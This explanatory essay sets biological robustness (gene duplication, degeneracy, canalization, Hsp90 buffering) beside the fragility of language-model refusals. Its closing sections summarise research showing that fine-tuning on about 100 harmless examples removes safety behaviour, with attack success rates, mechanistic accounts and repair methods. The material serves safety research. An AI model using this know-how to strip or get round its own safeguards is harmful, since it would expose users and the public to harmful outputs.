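Of the roughly 1,240 harmless deletions in the yeast data on duplicate genes, about 740 were in genes with a duplicate and about 500 were in genes without one. If the duplicate explains all 740, spare copies account for 59% of the harmless deletions. Gu, Steinmetz and colleagues estimated 23% by subtraction. Something other than a recognizable copy must therefore explain between 41% and 77%.

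Kitami and Nadeau (2002) had also found that in human and mouse metabolism, biochemical networks contributed more to buffering than gene duplication did. The finding by He and colleagues that important yeast genes duplicate less often also supports Wagner, because it suggests that even the 23% figure is too high.

Still, this argument works by elimination, so it shows how much robustness copies fail to explain but not what explains the rest. Papp, Pál and Hurst (2004) simulated yeast metabolism and found that many apparently dispensable genes were needed under conditions that laboratories had not tested. Duplicates and the rerouting of chemical flows each covered fewer of the apparently dispensable genes. If that holds beyond metabolism, much of the 41% to 77% is not robustness.

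Distributed robustness need not come from degeneracy, either. A cell can often lose some of an enzyme in a chain of chemical reactions with little effect because another step limits the overall rate, not because another part has taken over the missing enzyme's work. Conversely, duplicate genes that have diverged, like those for the red and green pigments of the eye, are partly degenerate, though counting copies would class them as redundant. Whitacre accepts that degeneracy's total contribution to biological robustness is unknown.

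### How slack travels through a network

The ring and the two pairs of copies had the same scores, but they do not cope equally well with damage. *Networked buffering* (Whitacre and Bender, 2010) explains that when parts overlap in a chain, spare capacity in one place can help somewhere else, even if no single part can do both jobs.

Suppose the four lamps stand for jobs, and each part can do only one at a time. Only jobs 1, 2 and 3 need doing. In the ring, part 1–2 does job 1, part 2–3 does job 2, part 3–4 does job 3, and part 4–1 is idle. Suppose we then destroy part 3–4.

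1. Job 3 is open, but the idle part cannot do it.
2. Part 2–3 switches to job 3, which leaves job 2 open.
3. Part 1–2 switches to job 2, which leaves job 1 open.
4. The idle part takes job 1.

In this way, the ring survives the loss of any one part. With two pairs of copies, jobs 1 and 2 occupy both of the 1–2 parts, while job 3 occupies only one of the 3–4 parts. If either 1–2 part fails, either job 1 or job 2 goes undone, even though a 3–4 part is idle. The pairs survive only two of the four possible losses, although they have as many parts as the ring, the same total abilities and the same amount of slack.

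Whitacre and Bender tested the idea in a simulated cell. Each gene makes one protein, and each protein can bind at most two kinds of target. Let $\delta_{ij}$ be 1 if protein *i* can bind target *j* and 0 if it cannot, and let $M_{ij}$ be the amount of work that protein *i* currently does on target *j*. Every protein has the same total capacity λ, and the trait $T_j$ is the sum of all the work on target *j*:

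$$T_j=\sum_i M_{ij}\,\delta_{ij},\qquad \sum_j M_{ij}\,\delta_{ij}=\lambda$$

The environment sets a required level for each trait, and the cell is penalized if any trait falls short. Disabling a gene sets all its $\delta_{ij}$ to 0. The remaining proteins then make small random changes to how they divide their work, and keep those that benefit the cell as a whole. In the redundant cells, proteins come in groups with identical abilities, while in the degenerate cells, no two proteins have the same pair of targets.

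The degenerate cells survived more combinations of gene losses, and their advantage grew with the size of the system. They also coped better with changes in the environment, especially large ones. Whitacre and Bender then repeated the gene-loss experiment but let only proteins that shared a function with the lost one change their work. The redundant cells did as well as before, but the degenerate cells fell to the same level. Roughly half of the degenerate cells' robustness had therefore come from proteins that had no function in common with the missing one. Similarly, if only the neighbours of a lost part may switch jobs, the ring survives two losses out of four, as the pairs do.

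Losing a single gene in a degenerate cell sometimes changed the work of many proteins, but the changes were mostly slight. An experimenter could easily miss such a response in a real cell. A very small amount of slack was enough to spread the response, and adding more than 2% made little further difference.

In related simulations, Whitacre and Bender found that redundant cells resisted mutation but could reach few new traits, while degenerate cells could resist mutation and still reach many. They acknowledge that plain copies are easier to understand and manage, and that they work well when the likely failures are predictable.

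The model makes rerouting easy because contributions simply add up, any two functions can go together in one protein, and every protein meets the same mixture of targets. Whether a protein's change is kept also depends on the state of the whole cell, which a real protein cannot detect, though competition for targets might have a similar effect. Whitacre and Bender say that parts must respond quickly compared with the disturbances they face. Rerouting stops at any part that changes jobs too slowly or cannot change at all.

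They also point out that about half of yeast's robustness seems to come from distributed effects, as in their model. The resemblance is limited, because the other half in the yeast studies comes from duplicate genes. The degenerate cells had no duplicates, so the local half of their robustness came from dissimilar proteins.

### The other meaning of degeneracy

In singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's mathematical theory of learning, degeneracy is a property of a neural network's weights. The weights are degenerate if you can change them in some direction without changing the loss, the network's average error on its data. For example, if a network multiplies its input by a weight *a* and then by a weight *b*, its output depends only on the product *ab*, so doubling *a* and halving *b* doesn't change the loss.

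The theory measures the volume of the region of weight settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, where λ is now the learning coefficient, not a protein's capacity. With *d* weights and no degeneracy, λ is *d*/2. Degeneracy lowers λ, which leaves a larger region of nearly equivalent settings.

Two weights, *a* and *b*, each between −1 and 1, could have the loss $a^2+b^2$ or the loss $a^2$, in which *b* has no effect. When ε is 0.01, the loss is below ε for about 0.8% of all settings under $a^2+b^2$ and 10% under $a^2$. When ε is 0.0001, the shares are about 0.008% and 1%.

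A low λ means that a small random change to the weights is more likely to leave the loss almost unchanged. The nearest biological counterpart is the share of mutations that leave a trait intact, not the ability of one part to replace another. This robustness also applies only to the data used to compute the loss. If those data contain no harmful requests, a model's refusals can change a great deal while the loss stays the same.

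A change that creates degeneracy in one sense can remove it in the other. Suppose two identical units add their outputs, with weights *a* and *b*. Only the sum *a* + *b* matters, so raising *a* and lowering *b* by the same amount changes nothing. The weights are degenerate in Watanabe's sense, but a biologist would call the units redundant. If a different unit replaces one of them and gives the same output on most inputs but not all, the units become degenerate in Edelman and Gally's sense. But the inputs on which they disagree now determine *a* and *b* separately, so the weights are no longer degenerate in Watanabe's sense. Flat directions in a language model's weights are therefore no evidence of degenerate refusal mechanisms. To find those, a researcher has to disable one mechanism and check whether another still produces the refusal.

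## Canalization: development that absorbs variation

Spare copies and substitute parts help an organism that has lost a part. C. H. Waddington was interested instead in why development reaches the same result from starting points that are never quite the same. He pictured a developing cell as a ball rolling down a slope with several valleys, each leading to a normal outcome, such as a type of tissue. A small push sends the ball a little way up the side of its valley, and it rolls back down. Gursky, Panok and colleagues (2011) explain in *Mechanisms of gap gene expression canalization in the Drosophila blastoderm* that genetic differences change the shape of the landscape slightly, but the ball still stays near the valley floor, so the differences have little effect on the outcome.

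### Waddington's selection experiments

If development hides genetic differences, disturbing development should expose them. Waddington, in *Selection of the genetic basis of an acquired character*, reported a test on fruit flies, whose wings normally have short crossveins joining the long veins. He heated a wild-type stock to 40 °C for four hours, a little less than a day after the flies had formed pupae. About 40% emerged without a complete set of crossveins. He then bred one line from these flies and another from the rest, and heated every generation. After 15 generations, over 90% of the first line and under 16% of the second lacked a complete set after heating. The original flies must therefore have differed genetically in how they responded to heat, although their wings had looked alike without it.

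In the twelfth generation of the first line, crossveinless flies began to appear among flies that Waddington had not heated. He called this genetic assimilation (Waddington 1953, *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character*). A threshold is enough to explain it, without assuming that the flies inherited an effect of the heat. Suppose that heat and genes both push a fly towards the defect, which appears only when the total push passes a certain level. Let the total follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and let heat add 4. If 40% of heated flies have the defect, only about one unheated fly in 90,000 does. Once selection has raised the share among heated flies to 90%, about one unheated fly in 300 has it.

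Fanti, Piacentini and colleagues repeated the procedure with modern sequencing and found that mutations arising during the experiment can also produce assimilation, according to the genetics blog Genes to Genomes. But existing variation more easily explains why selection worked so quickly in both directions.

### Flat stretches in the developmental curve

A threshold is an extreme case of a curved relationship between an input to development and the resulting trait. Let *x* be the input, such as the amount of a signalling protein, and let the trait be *z* = *f*(*x*). If the input varies only slightly around its average $\bar{x}$, the curve is almost straight over that range, and its slope $f'(\bar{x})$ determines how much of the variation gets through:

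$$\sigma_z^2 \approx \big[f'(\bar{x})\big]^2\,\sigma_x^2$$

Here $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_z^2$ are the variances of the input and the trait. Many biological responses level off as the input rises, as this one does:

$$z=\frac{x^4}{1+x^4},\qquad f'(x)=\frac{4x^3}{(1+x^4)^2}$$

The last column of the table gives the standard deviation of the trait when that of the input is 0.1.

| Average input *x* | Trait *z* | Slope | Spread of the trait |
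|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.037 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.016 | 0.0016 |

The same input noise has about 60 times less effect at *x* = 3 than at *x* = 1. The system absorbs this noise without detecting or correcting errors, because an organism that makes more of the protein than it needs is on a flat part of the curve.

A mutation can therefore also make a trait more variable without making development noisier. If it lowers the input from 3 to 1.5, the trait falls only from 0.99 to 0.84, but its spread becomes about 23 times as large. Waddington and others noticed that flies and other organisms with major mutations tend to vary more than normal ones. They attributed this to the breakdown of an evolved buffer, but the curve alone would produce the same pattern.

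Green, Fish and colleagues (2017), in *Developmental nonlinearity drives phenotypic robustness*, tested this in mice. They varied the activity of *Fgf8*, a gene for a signalling protein needed for the face to form. By combining altered versions of the gene, they bred mice of nine genotypes, whose average *Fgf8* activity ranged from 14% to 110% of normal. In some genotypes activity was low throughout the body from fertilization, while in others the loss began later and mainly affected the outer layer of tissue. They scanned 156 embryos and 187 newborns and recorded the positions of 38 landmarks on each embryo and 76 on each newborn skull.

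Above about 40% of normal, the gene's activity had almost no effect on the average face or on how much faces varied. Below 40%, the average shape changed sharply and littermates of the same genotype became much less alike. The curve fitted to the embryos is about 24 times steeper at 20% of normal than at 80%. It accounts for 54% of the variation in an overall shape score among embryos, and a similar curve accounts for 84% among newborns. These percentages apply only to the aspect of shape that changes with *Fgf8*. In a straight-line analysis, *Fgf8* explained 7.1% of all shape variation in embryos and 16.4% in newborns.

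A rival explanation is that too little *Fgf8* makes the activity of other genes more variable. Green and colleagues found no sign of this. Neither *Fgf8* activity nor the activity of genes across the genome varied more in the low-activity genotypes than in the others. But 15 genes that *Fgf8* controls directly did change their response. Their activity was flat over the upper range and began to shift when *Fgf8* activity fell to around 40–50% of normal, so at least part of the curve arises well before the face has formed. The data are thinnest at the bottom of the range, because most newborns of the most severe genotype were too misshapen for the researchers to place all the landmarks.

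### Attractors in the fruit-fly embryo

A flat curve reduces variation in a single step. Development can also reduce it gradually, if different starting states move towards the same end state. Mathematicians call such an end state an attractor, and the set of starting states that lead to it is its basin. A simple example is a quantity *x* that changes at the rate

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x-x^3$$

It stops changing at 1 and at −1, which are both attractors, and the boundary between their basins is at 0. Differences between cells that start in the same basin eventually disappear. For example, two cells that start at 0.2 and 0.6 are at 0.83 and 0.98 after two units of time, and less than 0.03 apart after three. But small differences across the boundary grow, so two cells that start at 0.1 and −0.1 end up 2 apart.

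The best-studied biological case is the fruit-fly embryo in its first hours. The mother leaves a supply of the protein Bicoid at the front end of the egg, and its concentration falls towards the back. A handful of gap genes respond to this gradient and divide the embryo into broad bands, which later guide the formation of body segments. The gradient varies a good deal between embryos, and at first the bands do too. Surkova, Spirov and colleagues (2009) report in *Canalization of Gene Expression and Domain Shifts in the Drosophila Blastoderm* that the standard deviation of the peak level of one gap gene, *Krüppel*, fell from 33.0 about 47 minutes before gastrulation, when the embryo starts to fold into layers, to 17.4 three minutes before.

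To find out why, Surkova and colleagues analyzed a model of four gap genes that regulate one another. The model covers 58 cell nuclei along the embryo, which gives it 232 changing quantities, too many to picture. They left out the diffusion of proteins between nuclei so that they could study each nucleus separately. This hardly altered the order and position of the bands. In the front part of the embryo, the four protein levels in each nucleus move towards a fixed combination. Behind a point 53% of the way along the egg, the protein levels in different nuclei instead converge on a curve and then drift along it together. This drift explains why the bands in the rear half move forward while becoming more precise.

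An attractor guarantees agreement only in the long run, and the fly embryo has about 100 minutes. After that, other genes use the bands to place structures with a precision of a single nucleus, so later corrections are useless. Surkova and colleagues therefore had to show that the variation shrinks within those 100 minutes. A similar question for language models is whether variation shrinks soon enough during early training, their nearest counterpart to development.

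Gursky and colleagues extended the analysis to Bicoid gradients from 88 embryos and followed the rear border of one band, where the gap gene *hunchback* switches off. The mother also supplies some Hunchback protein, which thins out towards the back. Nuclei that start with enough of it end up at an attractor with high *hunchback* activity, and the rest at one with low activity. The border forms where the mother's supply crosses the edge between the two basins. A different Bicoid gradient moves this edge, but the edge's shape keeps the crossing point from moving far.

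Gursky and colleagues acknowledge that the measurements exaggerate the differences between Bicoid gradients, so the embryo corrects less variation than it appears to. They repeated the analysis with gradients adjusted to be as similar as possible. The other simplifications in the model are less of a concern, because the same research group had earlier used the model to predict which interactions between gap genes reduce variation, and confirmed the predictions in embryos.

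### Hsp90 and hidden variation

Curves and attractors belong to particular traits, but many biologists have also looked for genes that buffer the whole organism. Their main candidate is the gene for Hsp90, a chaperone protein that helps other proteins fold into their working shapes. When Rutherford and Lindquist impaired Hsp90 in fruit flies, one strain developed deformed eyes and another developed deformed wings, and the flies' descendants inherited the defects. Biologists usually interpret this as evidence that Hsp90 lets slightly faulty proteins work normally. On this view, damaged proteins occupy Hsp90 during stress, and the effects of the hidden faults appear all at once. Because Hsp90 would then store variation and release it when conditions change, biologists call it an evolutionary capacitor, after the electrical component that stores charge.

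For the stored variation to help a species adapt, some of it has to be useful. Most of the traits released in animals by blocking Hsp90 are harmful, according to Sayed, Şahin and colleagues (2025) in *HSP90 as an evolutionary capacitor drives adaptive eye size reduction via atonal*, but they found an exception in the red flour beetle. They suppressed the Hsp90 gene in male pupae, and 32 of the 757 grandchildren they examined had small eyes, a trait nobody had seen in this population before. All 32 came from two of 15 pairings, in which a little over a quarter of the offspring had small eyes. A quarter is the share expected if each parent carried one copy of a recessive variant, which has an effect only in animals with two copies.

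A drug that blocks Hsp90 also produced small-eyed beetles in three separate trials, at rates between 0.6% and 5.1% at the higher dose. When the researchers crossed small-eyed beetles from the drug and gene-suppression experiments, all the offspring had small eyes, so the same gene was responsible in both. This suggests that the variant was already present in the population, since a new mutation would be unlikely to hit the same gene twice. Sequencing pointed to *atonal*, a gene for eye development. Suppressing *atonal* also gave beetles small eyes, and suppressing Hsp90 lowered the activity of *atonal*.

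The small-eyed beetles' compound eyes had about 75% fewer units. These beetles had as many offspring as their normal-eyed siblings in a normal cycle of light and dark, and more under constant light, with an average of 24.3 against 18.3. The trait persisted for generations in beetles with normal levels of Hsp90, much as Waddington's flies eventually lost their crossveins without heat. Some buffering remained, though. In the normal light cycle, 19.4% of the offspring of normal-eyed carriers had small eyes, below the expected 25%. Under constant light, 25.4% did.

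### Robustness or interactions between mutations?

The biologists Mark Siegal and Jun-Yi Leu object that many such claims confuse robustness with epistasis, in which the effect of one mutation depends on another. Finding hidden variation after disabling a gene does not show that the gene made the organism robust. *Histone Variant HTZ1 Shows Extensive Epistasis with, but Does Not Increase Robustness* (Richardson, Uppendahl and colleagues, 2013), which Siegal co-wrote, explains why with an imaginary gene that has two versions, X1 and X2.

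Suppose that ten mutations are possible elsewhere in the genome. X1 hides the effects of mutations 1 to 6, and X2 hides those of mutations 4 to 9, so the two versions provide equal robustness. In a population with X1, natural selection removes mutations 7 to 10, whose effects are visible, while mutations 1 to 6 accumulate. If an experimenter then replaces X1 with X2, mutations 1 to 3 start to have effects, and X1 looks like a buffer. X2 would look like one if the population had started with X2 and the experimenter had switched it to X1. Even if X2 also hid mutation 10, and so provided more robustness than X1, switching from X1 to X2 would still reveal mutations 1 to 3.

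A simulation described in *Channelling Evolution* adds to the doubt. Knocking out one of its ten interacting genes released a large amount of hidden variation, although none of the ten had a special buffering role.

A fair test needs mutations that selection has not yet acted on. Researchers can get these by repeatedly restarting lines of yeast from randomly chosen colonies, as in the experiment on ancient duplicate genes. Richardson and colleagues took 79 such lines and deleted *HTZ1*, the gene for a protein that helps package DNA, from a copy of each. They compared the shapes of the cells using 33 combined measurements. Without *HTZ1*, genetically identical cells varied more on all 33 measurements, and clearly more on 30. The differences between lines, which reflect their mutations, grew on four measurements and shrank on five. *HTZ1* thus makes cell shape robust to random noise but not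 to mutation, even though its effect on shape depended strongly on which mutations a line carried.

In *Selection Transforms the Landscape of Genetic Variation Interacting with Hsp90*, Geiler-Samerotte, Zhu and colleagues (2016) did a similar test of Hsp90 itself. They used 94 lines that had accumulated mutations for about 2,062 generations, and blocked Hsp90 with a drug dose low enough to leave growth almost unchanged. If Hsp90 hides new mutations, blocking it should make the lines less alike. The lines became more alike on 7 of 29 combined measurements of cell shape and did not clearly become less alike on any, so Hsp90 was, if anything, amplifying the effects of new mutations.

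Blocking Hsp90 had the opposite effect in four collections of yeast from breweries and the wild, whose genetic differences had survived natural selection. It tended to increase the differences between strains, as the earlier studies had found. The researchers also crossed two distantly related strains and tested 78 of the offspring. Each mutation in these offspring had been through selection, but the combinations were new, and blocking Hsp90 again tended to make the strains more alike. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues conclude that selection leaves behind the variants that Hsp90 happens to hide, which gives a false impression of robustness. In every collection, Hsp90 mostly affected which strains had, for example, the longest cells, rather than how much the strains differed overall.

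Defenders of buffering have replied in several ways. *The effect of mutational robustness on the evolvability of multicellular organisms* (2023) accepts the yeast results but interprets them as evidence that long selection for a stable trait produces robust genotypes, while unselected mutations vary widely in their effects. That may be right, but it attributes robustness to the surviving genotypes rather than to Hsp90. In their 2024 review, Tawfeeq and colleagues reserve the term "buffer gene" for genes that influence an exceptionally broad range of mutations, whether or not they evolved to do so. This definition distinguishes Hsp90 from ordinary genes, but a gene that meets it could still amplify as many mutations as it hides.

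Better evidence for buffering comes from bacteria. The review describes experiments in which *E. coli* and other bacteria accumulated mutations largely without selection. Producing extra GroEL, another chaperone, improved the growth of the mutated cells but not that of their ancestors. This comparison avoids the bias that Siegal and Leu describe, although it tests extra GroEL rather than the usual amount. *Genes Confer Similar Robustness to Environmental, Stochastic, and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast* (2010) found that yeast genes that protect against environmental change or noise tend to protect against the loss of other genes. The pattern has exceptions, such as *HTZ1*, but it suggests that mutational robustness could be a side effect of coping with changeable surroundings.

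A more recent candidate is *GIM3*, whose protein helps fold parts of the cell's internal skeleton. In a screen of about 4,500 yeast genes, *GIM3* was among the strongest buffers against new mutations. Tawfeeq, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2026), in *Gim3 buffers and potentiates de novo mutations that affect fluconazole susceptibility*, then tested whether the gene can also amplify the effects of mutations. They treated yeast with a chemical that caused roughly 86 to 124 mutations per genome and spread the cells on food containing a high dose of fluconazole, an antifungal drug. No colonies grew from untreated yeast, but among treated yeast, cells with *GIM3* formed about four times as many colonies as cells without it. Both kinds of cell formed similar numbers of colonies when the food contained no drug, and *GIM3* did not affect the drug resistance of unmutated yeast. The gene was therefore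 helping new mutations to have an effect, perhaps by stabilizing altered proteins that would otherwise fall apart.

The researchers also removed *GIM3* from resistant mutants and found that more than 80% had depended on it to grow well on the drug. This figure is open to the objection about Hsp90, because the mutants had become resistant in cells with *GIM3*, so mutations that work only without the gene could not appear among them. The fourfold difference is more convincing, since both groups of cells faced the drug with fresh mutations. So whether *GIM3* acts as a buffer or an amplifier depends on the mutation and the surroundings.

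### When canalization evolves

Like a spare gene copy, canalization against mutation benefits only those descendants that carry a mutation, so selection for it is weak. Rünneburger and Le Rouzic (2016), in *Why and how genetic canalization evolves in gene regulatory networks*, used simulations to find out when it is strong enough to matter. Each of their 5,000 simulated individuals has six genes that switch one another up or down. A table of numbers *W* records the strength of each influence, and the activity of the genes, *S*, changes in steps:

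$$S_{t+1}=f(W S_t)$$

The function *f* is an S-shaped curve that keeps every gene's activity between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on). After 16 steps, an individual's chance of reproducing depends on whether its gene activity has settled and on how close the activity of two of the genes is to a target level. Mutations change entries in *W*. To measure canalization, the researchers gave each individual 100 different mutations, one at a time, and calculated how much gene activity varied among the mutants.

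Over 10,000 generations, the size and frequency of mutations affected robustness most. Raising them reduced the spread of gene activity among mutants from about 0.03 to 0.0005, mainly in the four genes without a target. Network size and the number of connections had less influence. Populations whose mutations are rare and mild therefore experience little selection for robustness to them.

According to *Temperature Stress Mediates Decanalization and Dominance of Gene Expression in Drosophila melanogaster*, most models of canalization assume that it evolves under stabilizing selection, which favors individuals close to an optimum. Rünneburger and Le Rouzic found that the effect of this selection depends on where the optimum is. Genes became extremely robust when the optimum was full activity or none, but stayed fragile when it was halfway, with a spread among mutants of 0.08, compared with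 0.004 for the genes without an optimum. Adding selection for a halfway optimum made the network less canalized on average than selection for settled activity alone.

The slope of *f* explains the difference. With the settings in the simulations, the slope at half activity is about 25 times the slope at 99% activity. A gene that has to be fully on can have far more activating signals than it needs, and then losing one hardly matters. A gene that has to stay at half activity lacks this protection, because any extra signal would push it off its target. Rünneburger and Le Rouzic call the first case redundant regulation.

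They also found that networks evolve to have fewer genes in which mutations do harm. Genes that are not under selection themselves gradually lose their influence on the genes that are, so mutations in the unselected genes become harmless. This works only if some genes are free to change. When the researchers selected for intermediate expression in all six genes, which blocks both mechanisms, canalization hardly evolved. Many earlier simulations selected for genes that are fully on or fully off. Rünneburger and Le Rouzic suspect that these studies overestimated how common canalization is, since many real genes probably have an optimum somewhere in between.

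### Hidden variation and resistance to change

The flat part of the developmental curve is one place where cryptic variation builds up. When the average input is 3, individuals with genetically different inputs can look almost the same. If heat or a mutation then lowers everyone's input to about 1.5, the same genetic differences have about 23 times as much effect. This can happen without a new mutation, and it affects many individuals in the same generation. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues suggest that variation released this way probably contributes to complex human diseases.

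Small eyes in beetles show that released variation can occasionally be an advantage, but this doesn't mean that buffering evolved to store variation for emergencies. Green and colleagues consider that implausible because selection would have to favor whole groups for a benefit that comes much later. Curved responses would hide variation anyway, as a side effect.

A buffered trait is also harder for natural selection or a breeder to change. Raising the input from 1 to 1.5 increases the trait by 0.34, while raising it from 3 to 3.5 increases it by less than 0.006. When Green and colleagues applied their model to the mouse face, they found that even strong selection on its shape would produce little or no response through *Fgf8*, as long as the gene's activity stayed above 40% of normal. This may be why *Fgf8* and *Shh*, both essential for building a face, are missing from the growing list of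 genes that explain why healthy faces differ.

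## How further training disturbs a model's safety behaviour

Refusal in a language model is easy to change, unlike a buffered trait such as the shape of a mouse's face. Companies and researchers routinely fine-tune a finished model on their own material, such as medical questions or support records. This training changes what the model refuses even though they don't intend it to, so a robust design must first withstand ordinary fine-tuning, and then deliberate attacks.

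### A hundred harmless examples

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how little training it takes to disturb a model's safety behaviour. They used two released assistants, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion. They gave some copies extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples, and these copies then answered none of the harmful requests in the HEx-PHI test set. Then they fine-tuned every copy on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, in five passes with batches of 20, which updated the weights only 25 times.

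The table gives the attack success rate before and after, along with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%.

| Model | Attack success, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, as released | 6.2% → 75.4% | 68.6% → 55.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 256 safety examples | 0% → 85.7% | 66.5% → 52.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 10,000 safety examples | 0% → 59.6% | 63.1% → 47.2% |
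| Qwen2.5, as released | 7.3% → 63.6% | 74.3% → 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 256 safety examples | 0% → 72.4% | 74.0% → 70.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 10,000 safety examples | 0% → 67.5% | 73.7% → 68.7% |

Training on a hundred examples from Dolly, another harmless collection, produced rates between 64.5% and 79.6%. A perfect safety score before this training did not predict how much safety behaviour would remain afterwards. The Llama copy with 256 extra safety examples was safer than the released model before the training but less safe after it.

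Guo and colleagues argue that refusal is more fragile than other skills. For comparison, they trained separate copies of the models on science questions and then on the same 100 Alpaca examples. Accuracy on the science questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4% in Llama and from 96.1% to 91.4% in Qwen. The contrast with refusal is clear in Qwen, which also lost only 3 to 5 points on MMLU, but it is weaker in Llama. The Llama copy with the most safety training lost about two fifths of its margin over guessing on MMLU, so these 25 updates damaged much more than refusal. Other researchers attribute part of the fragility to overly aggressive training settings, which fits the Llama results.

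### Between recognizing harm and refusing

Guo and colleagues propose that a model learns to recognize harmful content during pretraining, and that safety training mainly adds a step near the output that turns this recognition into a refusal. In their account, fine-tuning on harmless data disrupts that step but leaves the recognition in place. This would help explain why AI assistants often answer requests that they can identify as harmful when asked.

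Reading each layer's activations as if they were the final layer's shows which words the model would produce if it stopped there. In the aligned Llama model, refusal words gain strength through the later layers and overtake compliance words. After fine-tuning, refusal words still gain strength, but compliance words rise earlier and higher.

The researchers also copied activations from the aligned model into the damaged one, one layer at a time. Copying the final layer removed 96.9% of the difference between the two models' preference for refusal. This is weak evidence of where the damage lies, because the final layer's activations almost completely determine the next word, so copying them would restore refusal wherever the damage was. Copying earlier layers had a weaker effect, which is more informative because it suggests that the damaged model's later layers push a response back towards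 compliance even when the earlier layers' activations favour refusal.

Refusal is also easy to restore. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful replies back to 0%, and after 5,000 harmless examples, 50 were enough. Starting each reply with an apology such as "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in one Llama copy and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another, without changing the weights. This fits other evidence that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of a reply. But a model that refused everything would pass both tests, so unless the repaired model still answers harmless requests, its quick recovery isn't good evidence that it never lost the ability to recognise harmful ones.

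Guo and colleagues' last argument concerns sharpness, or how strongly a small change to the weights can affect refusals. Safety training lowered sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. Training on the harmless examples then raised it by a factor of 11.2 in part of the final layer, compared with 1.2 for the science questions. It is hard to tell whether changes in sharpness cause changes in refusal or result from them. The researchers calculated sharpness from the weight changes that would make a correct refusal more likely, which are tiny when the model is already almost certain to refuse. Sharpness would therefore fall as a model learned to refuse and rise as it stopped refusing, whatever the reason.

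If the account is right, the final step is a shared point of failure. Even if a model had ten ways of recognizing a dangerous request, damage to that step could disable all of them at once, much as a single mutation in a regulator can silence both copies of a gene.

### Why missing the sensitive directions at first is not enough

Refusals seem to depend on only a few directions among a model's billions of weights, so training on unrelated material should nearly always miss them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer an explanation of why it does not. For a small change Δθ to the weights of an aligned model, they write the damage to a safety skill as

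$$\text{damage}\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$$

Here *F* is the Fisher matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's safe answers are to each combination of weight changes. This sensitivity is large in only a few directions. If there are *d* such directions and *n* weights, about *d*/*n* of a random change's squared length lies in those directions. For 1,000 directions and 8 billion weights, that is one part in 8 million.

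Fine-tuning is not random, and each step changes where the next one leads. A toy case with two weights shows what can happen. Let *u* be a weight that the new task needs and *s* one that safety depends on. The aligned model is at *u* = 0 and *s* = 0, and moving *s* causes damage of ½*s*². Fine-tuning ignores that damage and minimizes only its own loss:

$$L=\tfrac12(u-1)^2+\tfrac12(s+u)^2$$

The slopes of this loss are

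$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u}=(u-1)+(s+u),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s}=s+u$$

At the start they are −1 and 0, so the first step raises *u* and leaves *s* exactly where it was. But now *s* + *u* is no longer zero, and lowering *s* reduces the loss. With steps of 0.1 times the slope, training proceeds like this:

| Steps | *u* | *s* | Damage to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
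| 2 | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.00005 |
| 5 | 0.34 | −0.07 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.22 | 0.023 |
| 20 | 0.67 | −0.46 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.99 | −0.98 | 0.48 |

Training ends at *u* = 1 and *s* = −1, where the loss is zero. Removing the safety-relevant part of the first update would not help, because the first update has no such part. Holding *s* at zero throughout would work, but the lowest possible loss would then be ¼, at *u* = ½. In a real network, the sensitive directions also turn as the weights change, so a defence would have to keep track of them.

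The general version uses the gradient *g*, which is the list of slopes at the start, and the matrix *H*, which describes how the slopes change from place to place. After a short training time *t*, the weights have moved by

$$\Delta\theta\approx -t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}\,Hg$$

The first term can have no component along the sensitive directions even when the second does. In the toy case *s* is about −*t*²/2 early on, so the damage is about *t*⁴/8, and training for twice as long does 16 times the damage. Springer and colleagues prove that damage grows at least this fast early in training if three conditions hold: sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, the first updates avoid those directions, and curvature then bends the path into them. A model could therefore pass a safety check early in fine-tuning and fail one soon afterwards.

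The paper calls the loss of alignment structurally inevitable, but its proof shows this only where the third condition holds. The paper does not measure that condition in real models, because doing so would take too much computation. Its experiments confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated and tested whether the final change in the weights overlapped with the sensitive directions. After full fine-tuning, the overlap separated harmful from harmless datasets fairly well, with one exception. The overlap did not separate them after fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that uses fewer resources by training small add-on matrices instead of all the weights.

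The damage also depended heavily on the model. On a scale from 1 to 5, full fine-tuning on 100 mathematics problems raised the harmfulness of a small Qwen model's answers from 1.24 to 3.42, but a small Llama model's only from 1.11 to 1.38. Fine-tuning on the same problems with LoRA left the Llama model at 1.10. This appears to contradict Springer and colleagues' statement that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful.

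An experiment by Guo and colleagues gives better support to the idea that later training steps do much of the harm. They used two methods to select the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. In the Llama copy with 256 safety examples, the attack success rate was 54.2% with one method and 61.8% with the other, compared with 83.0% for random examples. Choosing examples that looked safe at the start of training helped, but most of the damage still occurred. LoRA slowed the damage in the copy with 10,000 safety examples, where the rate was 11.0% after 100 harmless examples and 31.2% after 5,000.

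### Drift back towards pretraining

Unlike the two previous accounts, *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats the pretrained model as the state to which fine-tuning returns. It compares a model to two springs joined end to end. Pulling on the pair stretches the softer spring more. A large dataset acts as a stiff spring and a small one as a soft spring, so further training disturbs what the model learned from the small dataset far more. If the pretraining data are a thousand times larger than the safety data, the theory predicts about a thousand times as much change in the safety behaviour as in what the model learned from pretraining.

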